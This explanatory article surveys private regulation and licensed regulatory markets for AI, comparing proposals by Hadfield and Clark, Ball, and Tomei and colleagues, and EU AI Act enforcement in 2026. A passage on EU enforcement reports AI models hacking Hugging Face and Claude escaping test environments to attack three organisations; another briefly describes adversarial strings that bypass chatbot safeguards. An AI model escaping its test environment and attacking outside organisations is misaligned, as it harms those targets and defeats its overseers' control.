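# Private regulation and regulatory markets for AI

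## Ways of regulating AI, and where the idea of private regulators came from

In private regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), a body outside government sets requirements for the companies that build or use AI systems and checks that they comply. This body is called a private regulator, and it can be a business or a nonprofit. A private regulator whose main power is to grant or withdraw a certificate is called a certifier. In a regulatory market, several private regulators hold government licences and compete to regulate companies, roughly as accounting firms compete for audit clients. A government body called the licensing authority decides which private regulators may operate, audits them and can close them down.

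A small number of legal scholars and policy researchers developed the idea of private regulators for AI between 2017 and 2025. Most of them doubt that a government agency can write detailed rules for AI as fast as the technology changes, and several also distrust rules the industry writes for itself. Their proposals would let companies choose their own regulators, and the obvious worry is that companies will choose lenient ones. Some lawmakers have since borrowed from the proposals. Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and comes from the study of how governments regulate cars, banks, toys and factories.

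### Three ways to regulate a business

Under command-and-control regulation, the government prescribes what firms must do and punishes breaches itself. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes this as the traditional and most widely used approach, and gives an example in a footnote. California requires every car repair dealer who services air conditioning to own refrigerant identification equipment that meets a particular engineering standard. A dealer who works carefully without the equipment is still in breach. Rules like this are easy to enforce, since an inspector only has to check that the dealer has the equipment. But the government has to know in advance which equipment works, and has to rewrite the rules when better equipment appears.

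Outcome-based regulation specifies a required result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. Under Canada's toy safety rules, a doll fails if a sample of its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The manufacturer may use any fabric, dye or treatment that passes. A regulator can also set a target closer to the harm itself, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars instead of a test for their brakes. Clark and Hadfield point out that the required result may be a number or only a principle. The approach depends on being able to tell whether the result has been achieved. This is easy for burning fabric, but researchers disagree about how much anyone can yet measure the safety of an AI model.

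Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Clothing retailers turned to it after a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory in Bangladesh in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in 2013. Gap and other American retailers founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which drew up workplace safety standards for its members to write into their supply contracts and inspected factories for compliance. H&M and other European retailers gave up more control under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which allowed outside arbitrators to enforce its commitments. The Accord's governing board included trade unionists and had a chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Clark and Hadfield cite both schemes as private regulation that goes beyond voluntary compliance, because contracts make the standards enforceable.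 They criticize self-regulation in general for lacking political accountability, because no public official formally oversees the rules, even though an industry may adopt them to keep legislators away.

Many real schemes fall between these types. In management-based regulation, for example, the law requires a firm to assess the risks of its own business and write a plan for handling them, but leaves much of the plan's content to the firm. A firm that has no plan, or ignores its plan, faces a penalty. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes this approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk.

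### Standards, audits, certificates, licences and lawsuits

A standard is a written specification of how to make, do or test something. Anyone may write one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private nonprofit, publishes voluntary standards on matters from quality management to food safety. A standard becomes binding when a contract or a law adopts it. California's regulations, for example, require refrigerant equipment in garages to meet a specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a private membership organisation. Nike, Apple and Walmart use contracts to hold their suppliers to rules on working conditions and child labour.

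An audit examines whether a company does what a standard or a law requires. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) defines a third-party audit as an independent examination of a company's financial statements, operations or compliance. An audit often leads to a certificate, which formally recognises that the company has met the requirements. A licence is permission from an authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. For example, a bakery can follow a voluntary hygiene standard, pay an auditor to inspect its kitchen and display a certificate, or do none of this if it thinks customers do not care. But if the town licenses bakeries, it cannot legally operate without a licence.

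In the AI proposals, the state licenses the private regulator, and the AI company deals with that regulator. The word "licence" can mislead here because the company itself doesn't need one.

Unlike these approaches, tort liability usually applies after someone has been hurt. A tort is a wrongful act that injures another person or damages their property, and the victim can sue for compensation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) gives the example of a data centre that explodes through negligent management and damages the house next door, a case in which most people would agree that the data centre's owner should pay. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the company took too little care, while under strict liability the company pays however careful it was. In the United States, tort is mainly state law, so the rules vary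 by state, and judges and juries decide case by case how much care was enough.

Ball considers tort liability the country's default way of governing frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. His proposal therefore uses a safe harbour, which legally protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. A private body's certificate ordinarily does little more than improve a company's reputation, but with a safe harbour it can also protect the company from lawsuits.

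### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

The usual picture of regulation has two parties, a regulator (R) that makes rules and a target (T) that has to follow them:

R → T

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, put a third party at the centre of the analysis, the intermediary (I):

R → I → T

An intermediary is any person or organization that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect how the target behaves. It may be a commercial auditing firm, a charity that runs a fair-trade label or even another government agency. Some intermediaries supply expertise that the regulator lacks, or report on how a rule works in practice. Others monitor the target, or give the public reasons to trust it.

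Governments have long relied on private regulators. In the United States, bar associations regulate lawyers and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates securities brokers. These are membership organisations to which government has delegated authority. American securities regulation grew out of rules that stock exchanges had written for their own members.

Sometimes the intermediary and the target are the same company. European law gives people a right to have certain outdated results about them removed from search engines, and it leaves the search engines to judge the requests. Google estimated in 2016 that its internal panels were ruling on close to 600 claims a day. Clark and Hadfield see this as a slide back into self-regulation and attribute it to governments' limited money and technical skill. They expect AI to increase the pressure to regulate this way. They propose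 keeping an intermediary but making it an organisation independent of the target.

A follow-up article by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, *Enriching the RIT framework*, stresses that intermediaries have their own goals, and that it matters who selects them and how. In a regulatory market, the government first decides which private regulators may operate, and each company then picks one of them. A private regulator therefore needs both the government's approval and paying customers. Supporters expect competition for customers to produce cheaper and more inventive methods of regulation. It could also start a race to the bottom, in which private regulators win customers by being lenient, and the licensing authority is the only check on this.

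### From a book on law to three proposals for AI

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, laid the groundwork for the idea of private regulators in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. She treated legal rules as something in economic demand, because people and businesses need them to deal with one another reliably. Where demand is strong enough, a private supplier can sometimes profit by meeting it. The book was mainly about law in a complex global economy rather than AI.

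Hadfield and Jack Clark applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a preprint released in December 2019. They proposed that governments set the required results, license private regulators to achieve them and oblige companies to buy the regulators' services. Their worked example was the risk of adversarial attacks on commercial drones, in which someone feeds an AI model inputs that make it go wrong. They also examined four existing mixtures of public and private regulation. They saw credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings, but were more hopeful about private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of British legal services.

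When Clark and Hadfield wrote the founding text on AI regulatory markets, both had ties to OpenAI, a company that such a market would regulate. Clark worked there, and Hadfield, who was at the University of Toronto, listed it as an affiliation along with the Vector Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Even so, they objected that voluntary industry standards, though laudable, leave most of the power with businesses that have a conflict of interest.

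In April 2023 the pair published a new version, *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance*, with their names in the opposite order. By then Clark had co-founded Anthropic, another frontier developer. The law journal *Jurimetrics* published an updated version in 2026, which replaces drones as the main worked example with testing how useful frontier models would be to someone making biological weapons.

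In January 2025, Tomei and colleagues argued for using the commercial pressures that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors already exert. They were affiliated with the AI Objectives Institute, University College London, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers. They regard a regulatory market as one possible structure within which these pressures can operate, so their paper is more a survey of the wider subject than a rival to Hadfield and Clark's.

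Ball's paper followed in April. He names the 2023 paper among his largest sources of inspiration and keeps its competing, licensed private bodies, but makes joining voluntary, with the safe harbour as the reward. He was then a fellow at Fathom, a group that campaigned for laws of this kind, and also held posts at the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation. He states in the paper that the views are his alone, and notes in a footnote that Clark's company, Anthropic, would come under the scheme.

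These ties do not make the arguments wrong, and people who have worked inside AI companies know things about the technology that outsiders do not. But these companies have a direct interest in who regulates them and how strictly. The record of other industries is better evidence than any of these authors' expectations about whether a regulator stays strict when its customers can leave.

The table shows how the three proposals differ. Ball doesn't say in his seven-point outline who would pay the certifier, so his entry in that row is an inference from his remark that private bodies would compete on cost.

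| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Tomei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is joining compulsory? | Yes. Government obliges companies to hire a private regulator. | No. Frontier developers opt in. | No general duty, though governments may add mandates. |
| Who licenses the private body? | The government of each country in which it operates. | A government commission that a state or federal legislature authorises. | Nobody has to, but the mechanisms can also work inside a licensed market. |
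| Who pays? | The regulated company, through a contract with its regulator. | Probably the developer. | Mostly the companies involved, for example through insurance premiums. |
| What makes firms comply? | The legal duty to have a regulator, and penalties that the regulator may impose. | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse, which a firm can lose. | The price of insurance, and access to customers and capital. |

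## The argument against relying on one government agency or on industry alone

Hadfield, Clark and Ball all doubt that either a government agency or the industry can regulate AI alone, but they stress different reasons. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, concentrate on the missing detail and on who settles questions of value. Ball concentrates on the incentives of officials and the limits of public budgets. Put together, their case has four premises:

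1. AI companies need requirements precise enough to test a system against, and legislatures and agencies cannot write them or keep them current.
2. Industry could write them, but many would settle disputes about values, and people who answer to voters should settle those.
3. A single AI agency would attract lobbying from AI companies and from the professions AI threatens, and nobody could go elsewhere if it regulated badly.
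4. Government agencies lack the technology, the money and the trust of companies that the work requires.

If all of this is true, neither a government agency nor the industry can regulate AI adequately alone. Showing that private regulators could do better would take a further argument.

### Rules too vague to test against

Hadfield and Clark call the first problem the technical deficit, meaning that developers lack detailed rules about how their systems must perform. They cite Canada's flame test for dolls as an example of a sufficiently detailed rule. Similarly, American makers of flight software can satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by following the methods and tests in DO-178C, a standard from the private association RTCA. Hadfield and Clark find no equivalent for an AI system that has to be "fair", "explainable" or "robust".

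Fairness is one example of why the gap is hard to fill. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in one group but only 50 in the other would repay it. A model that predicts repayment perfectly has an error rate of zero for both groups, but it approves 80 people from one and 50 from the other. To approve 65 from each, the bank would have to turn down 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who would default. Equal error rates and equal approval rates are both common statistical definitions of fairness, and no useful model can meet both when the groups repay at different rates. If a law only requires fairness, the bank can't tell from it which definition to use.

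The European Union's AI Act, which leaves companies to manage their own risks, does not define how much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is acceptable. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and is therefore subject to the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This threshold determines which models the duties cover but does not set how safe those models must be. Ball adds that such thresholds quickly become outdated. Lawmakers wrote many of them before "reasoning" models appeared, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. He argues that those thresholds would have missed the new models, even though the models were plainly at the frontier.

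Governments know about the gap and expect standards bodies to fill it, but Hadfield and Clark doubt that they will. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess the impact of its systems, make sure its staff are competent and log how the systems behave. But the business decides which objectives to set and how to measure them, so two banks could both comply while using opposite definitions of a fair loan.

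The shortage of detail has already delayed European law. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals that they did this because the national authorities were late, and so were the harmonised standards that would let companies show that they comply. Private European bodies were responsible for writing those standards, so the delay supports Hadfield and Clark's doubts about standards bodies. But it also shows that moving work out of government doesn't by itself make it faster. Hadfield and Clark could reply that a standards committee, unlike a licensed private regulator, doesn't lose customers when it is late.

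Even a ban can need further detail. On 2 December 2026, the EU began prohibiting AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban were still a draft at that time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The main counterexample is China, which Hadfield and Clark themselves describe. Chinese rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and by the following year a technical committee of the national standards administration had turned them into numerical tests. A developer must compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second, so a model that refuses everything fails.

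Hadfield and Clark point out that Chinese law makes private companies maintain Communist Party organisations, which give the state a direct view of their work. They suggest this helps China regulate quickly. But a refusal test doesn't depend on such access, and a democratic government could adopt one. It is less clear whether the test is a good one, because the developer compiles the questions and could raise its score by choosing easy ones. Hadfield and Clark also say the effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown. They cite the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that China's approach appeases industry and gives the public few real protections.

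Governments can write some testable rules for AI, but Western governments have written few, and their rules mostly tell companies to manage risk without specifying a result. China's numerical requirements cover how often a model refuses questions, which is only a small part of how it behaves, so the difficulty of writing testable rules remains.

### Who settles questions of value

Hadfield and Clark's second complaint is the democratic deficit that results from leaving political trade-offs to private actors who don't answer to voters. At ISO, industry experts write the standards, and most of them work for companies that will adopt the results. Consumer groups and charities can take part, but few can pay someone to do it full-time. The public also has trouble getting access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer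 of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share copies. This may change in Europe, where the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public must have free access to standards that European law recognises as a way to comply.

More open procedures would not satisfy Hadfield and Clark, because they object to private bodies settling these questions at all. Early standards bodies dealt with telegraph coils, screw threads and steel rails, where the public had little reason to care which design won. Some of their standards did protect lives. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. But everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, so engineers could work out the details without deciding anything controversial.

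A 2021 ISO technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, lists sources of bias in AI systems and statistical ways to measure it. Elsewhere in the economy, however, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as unlawful discrimination, using legislation and past cases, and they may consider statistics only as evidence. In the loan example, a committee that chose equal error rates over equal approval rates would be deciding who gets credit. Hadfield and Clark consider technical standard-setting the wrong way to make that decision.

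Hadfield and Clark extend the objection to the safety work AI companies do in-house. Companies use people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones, and hire testers, known as red teams, to try to provoke harmful output. Hadfield and Clark call these methods ideal examples of regulatory technology, meaning tools that monitor or shape the conduct of a regulated business. The methods are expensive and need skilled staff. But a company's managers and directors decide what the methods should achieve, so the objection still applies even when the engineering is good.

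Still, many AI standards involve no dispute about values. Hadfield and Clark would leave engineers to work out how to stop a self-driving car from randomly losing control. A public body can also lead the standard-setting process. The EU's AI Office consulted academics, civil society groups and companies for several months to produce the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. But the code is voluntary. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta did not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security.

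The democratic deficit is therefore a sound objection to letting industry define discrimination or acceptable risk, but a weak objection to letting it write purely technical specifications. The objection also applies to private regulators. If a government tells them only to prevent "unjustifiable" discrimination, they will have to decide what is justifiable. Licensing brings that decision under public control only if the government defines the goal in enough detail or checks how the private regulator has interpreted it.

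### Lobbying and monopoly

Ball's case against a central agency comes from public choice economics, which studies the officials who write rules, the lobbyists who try to influence them and the politicians who supervise them as people with their own incentives. Economists in this tradition expect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Ball stresses that capture need not involve corruption. Companies know far more about a complex product than officials do, so officials tend to defer to them.

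Ball treats AI companies as one danger, but not the main one. He says technology firms have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out competitors. He gives more attention to the groups whose income AI may threaten, including schools and universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies. A general-purpose AI agency would give all of them one place to apply pressure. They could ask it, for example, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Ball cites a bill in the Nevada Senate as an example of such a requirement.

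The Nevada example only partly supports Ball's argument, because the bill was before a legislature, not an agency. Ball thinks elected politicians should deal with these conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical body. This is a fair argument about accountability, but it doesn't show that lobbying would work less well on politicians. His evidence of professions resisting new technology includes research on American bar regulators. Bar associations are private regulators, so this research suggests that private regulators can protect established professions too.

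Ball then asks why people who value competition almost everywhere else accept a monopoly in regulation. He reasons that if good regulation benefits society, its supply deserves the same scrutiny as the supply of other valuable goods. This comparison has an important limit, however. Someone who buys a bad loaf of bread can try another bakery, but a private AI regulator's customer is the AI company, and much of the harm from poor regulation would fall on other people.

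Government regulation is not usually a monopoly in practice either. The United States relied mainly on its existing regulators for transport, finance and other sectors, and by mid-2025 nearly all fifty states had introduced AI bills, according to Hadfield and Clark. In the EU, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models while national authorities enforce most other parts of the AI Act. Ball's argument is strongest against a new federal agency with power over all frontier AI. It applies to public regulation in general only to the extent that every regulator attracts lobbyists, and Ball accepts that lobbying is a risk under any approach. He claims only that competing private bodies would reduce the problem without eliminating it.

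### Staff, technology, money and trust

Ball leaves hiring off his list of problems that only governments face, although it is often the first practical objection to public regulation of AI because AI companies pay far more than governments do. He writes in a footnote that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may hold agencies back, but that by most accounts the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States had hired capable experts who put up with these obstacles to serve the public.

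The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, is the clearest example of technical expertise within government. The government founded it in November 2023 in the belief that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". It tests frontier models and develops new ways of testing them, but it lacks legal authority. Hadfield and Clark note that neither Britain nor the United States requires companies to use the evaluation tools their governments have developed.

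Those tools are hard to reconcile with another of Hadfield and Clark's claims, that the public sector will not build the regulatory technology AI needs because engineers on government salaries don't have the incentives or support to innovate. Ball argues more mildly that governing AI will probably require the regulator to use AI itself, and that government agencies adopt new technology slowly. Both arguments are plausible as generalisations about government, but the British institute shows that a small specialist unit can be an exception.

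An agency could also buy the technology. Hadfield and Clark describe how financial firms bought automated compliance tools from private suppliers after the 2008 crisis, when governments increased reporting requirements. Scholars at the time expected suppliers to provide tools to regulators as well, and some experiments had begun by 2021. In that arrangement, a private company builds the software and the public agency keeps the power to make and enforce the rules. Even if government is bad at inventing regulatory technology, that alone doesn't mean someone else has to regulate.

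Ball gives more specific evidence about money, using the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce. The bureau has enforced export controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022. Ball says that it lacks the funds to enforce them properly and works with outdated computer systems. He cites congressional testimony by Samuel Hammond, a colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, for the shortfall. When Ball wrote, a senator had warned that the bureau might lose 10.5% of its funding in 2025. This is only one agency, but it is a good test of his point because the controls have often had support from both parties in Congress, so a lack of political support cannot easily explain the shortage. By contrast, Ball expects philanthropists to fund private governance bodies generously.

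Underfunding would also weaken a licensing authority. Hadfield and Clark admit that their system would reduce the problem of limited public budgets but not remove it, and that the government would still need its own technical experts to judge the private regulators. They point to the FAA, whose oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes. Private money can pay for inspections and software, but it can pay for independent supervision of the inspectors only if lawmakers set up a levy or something similar.

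Public programmes can also disappear with a change of government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to notify the federal government when they trained one and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This is a serious weakness of regulation by executive order, though a new legislature could also abolish a licensing scheme.

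Ball's last practical concern is that AI companies may not trust a government agency with their information. Companies could learn from one another about security flaws and safety methods, but they need an intermediary because direct exchanges might expose them to antitrust investigations. They may fear that an agency would use what they share against them or pass it to another regulator. Ball thinks a neutral private body is better placed to be the intermediary, and he notes that the Frontier Model Forum already does this. But the forum is an industry body, and companies may trust it for the same reasons that would lead the public to want a stricter one. A regulator with legal powers can also demand information, so it doesn't have to rely on trust.

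### The European Commission's first months of enforcement

The EU is the most recent example of what a public regulator with legal powers can do. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents from makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission can also interview staff and cut a company off from the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

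The EU AI Office has a small staff for enforcing the AI Act. Days before its enforcement powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. AP reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries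 of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the office can then evaluate a model itself.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the European Commission had demanded information from both companies. On 6 November the Commission sent them further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

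It was uncertain whether the Act covered these incidents. Some lawyers argued that it applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. This question may become the first legal dispute between the Commission and the companies. It is also another example of the technical deficit, since lawmakers had not clearly settled what should happen when a model escapes from a test.

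Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that companies had answered the Commission's first requests and filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Her remarks give Ball's argument about trust some support, because a legal duty to report had not produced a complete account. But she added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A trusted private intermediary could not have passed on information that the companies didn't have.

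Supporters of strict public enforcement see a similar weakness. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to move from requests for information to evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

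By December 2026, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies. The Commission's power to evaluate models is strong evidence of its legal authority but weak evidence of its technical skill, because it has not announced the results of any evaluation under that power.

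The EU also faced political pressure. Soares reports that President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Ball's account of lobbying doesn't cover pressure from a foreign government, which a European licensing authority would also face if it withdrew the licence of a private regulator that American companies relied on.

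### From a weak agency to a private regulator

The evidence supports a modest version of the complaint about government. Agencies often have too little money, Western rules for AI are vague, and the one regulator with strong powers over frontier models was still mostly asking questions four months after it gained those powers. This evidence does not show how a private regulator would perform. Ball acknowledges that any body governing AI would face fast-changing technology, uncertain definitions, scarce experts and scientific questions that may have no good answers.

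Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to do better because they would attract investment. AI companies spend billions on making their systems more capable because they can profit from it, but nobody has a comparable commercial reason to develop ways of controlling those systems. They cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that only 2% of AI research concerned safety. A compulsory market for regulation would give investors a reason to back several competing methods, including some that fail, which an agency spending public money would find hard to justify. The 2% estimate does not show that a market would fund safety research better than research grants or public contracts would.

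They also expect supervision to become more manageable, because a government could oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies in a given field. This is an advantage where AI is widespread, as in hiring or lending, but it matters much less at the frontier. Ball notes that only a few companies build frontier systems, so the law can reach them without a large increase in the government's capacity. A government that licensed five private regulators to oversee five frontier developers would have no fewer organisations to supervise.

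## Hadfield and Clark: firms must hire a licensed private regulator

Hadfield and Clark propose requiring every company that builds or uses AI in a regulated field to sign a contract with a private regulator and pay for its services. The company can choose its regulator and later switch to another.

### From setting a target to revoking a licence

For self-driving taxis, for example, the government would first set an outcome, either a metric such as a maximum accident rate or a principle such as public confidence in road safety. For banks, the metric might be a minimum level of consumer access to credit, and the principle might be that auditors can trace every transaction. Officials would set these outcomes through the ordinary public process, and the private regulators would choose only how to achieve them. Hadfield and Clark rely on this division to answer their own complaint about the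 democratic deficit.

Organisations would then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. In the 2019 paper, the outcome was protecting commercial drones from adversarial attacks, and Clark and Hadfield suggested that applicants could submit attack success rates, performance audits and case studies. A first licence might cover only one class of AI model in drones, and a regulator that wanted more business would have to apply for a wider one.

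The government would license several private regulators and then require companies to hire one. A regulator would get its authority partly from its contract with the company and partly from the government, which would authorise it to fine its clients or impose requirements on them. In the 2019 version, it could also withdraw a client's permission to operate. The factory safety schemes in Bangladesh, by contrast, relied only on contracts.

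A private regulator could write rules, inspect and fine, much as an agency does, but Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that it would develop regulatory technology. A taxi regulator might require access to vehicle data and use machine learning to find driving behaviour that raises accident risk above a threshold. It could then tell the company to assess the risk, or use a tool to change the company's algorithms directly. A bank's regulator might require differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much from them about any one customer. It could prescribe the algorithm, or let the bank propose one and then test it.

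A company that found its regulator slow or expensive could switch to another. The licensing authority would have to make this practical, for example by requiring the old regulator to hand over the client's test sets and results so the new one doesn't have to start again. The authority could also cap each regulator's share of the market.

Finally, the government would check the results. It could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients, randomly sample bank transactions to look for money laundering, or try to break into the software of drones that a regulator had approved. If the results were poor, the government could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence, or attach conditions to it.

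Revoking a licence is hard because the regulator's clients must find another regulator. Suppose three regulators share the taxi market and none may hold more than 40% of it. If one loses its licence, the other two can cover at most 80% of the market. The authority would have to raise the cap, license a newcomer quickly or let some taxis run without a regulator. All three regulators would know this, so the threat of revocation would be weak. The market therefore needs more regulators than the minimum required to cover every company.

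Clark and Hadfield thought voters and journalists might find it easier to judge a licensing authority with a familiar job, such as airline safety, than one responsible for AI in general. For drones, however, they leaned towards a new body over the FAA, because of the FAA's record with the Boeing 737 MAX. They also noted that the law setting up the system would probably have to override other rules on the same subject, because otherwise companies would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

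### Competing on cost but not on quality

Hadfield and Clark claim that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, by which they mean how well a regulator achieves the public goal. They reason that every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcome, so a company can't shop for a lower standard, only for a cheaper or less burdensome way to meet it.

The drone example shows the kind of competition Clark and Hadfield want. One defence against adversarial attacks is to train the model on inputs designed to fool it. When they wrote, this training was expensive and could make a drone worse at its ordinary work. A regulator could win customers by inventing a form of training that was cheaper or did less harm to the drone's performance. The drone company would save money and the public would be just as safe.

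However, a regulator can also be cheap to obey because it is lenient. Suppose that obeying one regulator costs a taxi company $10 million a year and obeying another costs $6 million. The company saves $4 million by switching to the second, whether that regulator has better methods or just requires less, and it has little reason to find out which. The licensing authority has to find out, and the claim about quality depends on whether it can.

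An authority with plenty of data on frequent accidents could detect a bad regulator fairly reliably, but it would have much more difficulty with harms that are rare or take years to appear. Suppose the limit is two serious crashes per million miles, and the lenient regulator's clients have a true rate of three. If they drive only a million miles in a year, they have about a 42% chance of staying within the limit by luck, assuming the crashes are independent. If they drive 20 million miles, the chance falls below 1%.

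The government would also have to work out how much of a bad result was the regulator's fault. A regulator whose clients drive in snowy cities may have worse accident figures than a laxer competitor. Congestion is even harder to attribute, because one company's badly managed taxis slow down everyone else's. If the required outcome is a principle, such as keeping public confidence, two regulators with very different standards could both argue that they satisfy it.

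Even perfect detection would only hold regulators to the minimum their licences require. A regulator that exceeded this minimum, at a higher cost to its clients, would lose business unless someone rewarded the extra safety. Clark and Hadfield suggested two possible rewards. Good oversight reports could improve a regulator's reputation, which would help it where consumers care about safety, or the government could give a successful regulator temporary exclusive access to part of the market. With either reward, regulators would compete on quality above the minimum.

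In the 2023 version, Hadfield and Clark wrote that the threat to revoke licences required governments to keep the market competitive. The 2026 version adds that governments must develop the expertise to evaluate what private regulators achieve, and must make the threat realistic. This addition is significant because it makes the claim about quality depend on government competence. If the authority can't recognise poor regulation, the licence doesn't stop regulators from competing to be lenient.

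### Red-teaming for bioweapon risk

The 2026 version applies the system to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to help make a biological weapon. Its private regulators are companies that test models by attacking them. Hadfield and Clark chose this field partly because developers already pay for this testing. Frontier developers had begun to supplement their internal red teams with outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and in 2023 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons.

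A red team's work includes procedural tasks, such as choosing the testers and the tests, and technical ones. For example, researchers have trained models to produce strings of apparently meaningless characters that bypass a chatbot's safeguards when a user adds them to a question. Hadfield and Clark expect more investment to improve methods like this.

The government would first announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and set a deadline for every frontier model developer to have a paid contract with one. The requirement would apply whether developers release their models for anyone to download or keep them private. An expert group would issue the licenses.

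The group would begin with the general principle that a red-teaming company must show that its work justifies "high confidence" in a model's resistance to attack. Specifically, the model should withstand state-of-the-art attempts to make it more useful to terrorists and other non-state actors who want to produce toxins that the US Centers for Disease Control classifies as bioterror threats. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and state of the art. They could give early guidance to companies planning to apply, and would then judge the first applications on what those companies submitted.

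After that, the group would re-examine the licensed companies, probably often at first, and make the principle more specific as it learned. It could add qualitative or numerical requirements. For instance, it might first ask how a company recruits its biologists, and two years later require every company to spend a fixed number of expert hours attacking each model with every published method.

This lets a government start regulating before anyone knows the right metric. If a legislature wrote the test into law, it would have to amend the law whenever attackers found a new method, whereas an expert group would only have to change its licensing criteria.

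But it is less clear that this is outcome-based regulation. Hadfield and Clark say the group would focus on the outcome, which they define as high confidence that frontier models don't significantly increase the threat. The authority can't measure this by counting bioweapon attacks, as it counts taxi crashes, because there will hopefully be none. It would have to infer the outcome from how good the tests were, so in practice the experts would mostly be judging methods, much as a government agency does when it approves a laboratory.

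Competition could help the experts. If two licensed companies tested the same model and only one found a way past its safeguards, the authority would know that the other had missed it. Clark and Hadfield made a similar point about drones, arguing that data from several regulators would help a government check what each one says about its methods. But the experts would still need to know the latest attacks well enough to notice when every company had missed one, and the red-teaming companies and developers also want to hire people with that knowledge.

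### Seven regulators and three countries

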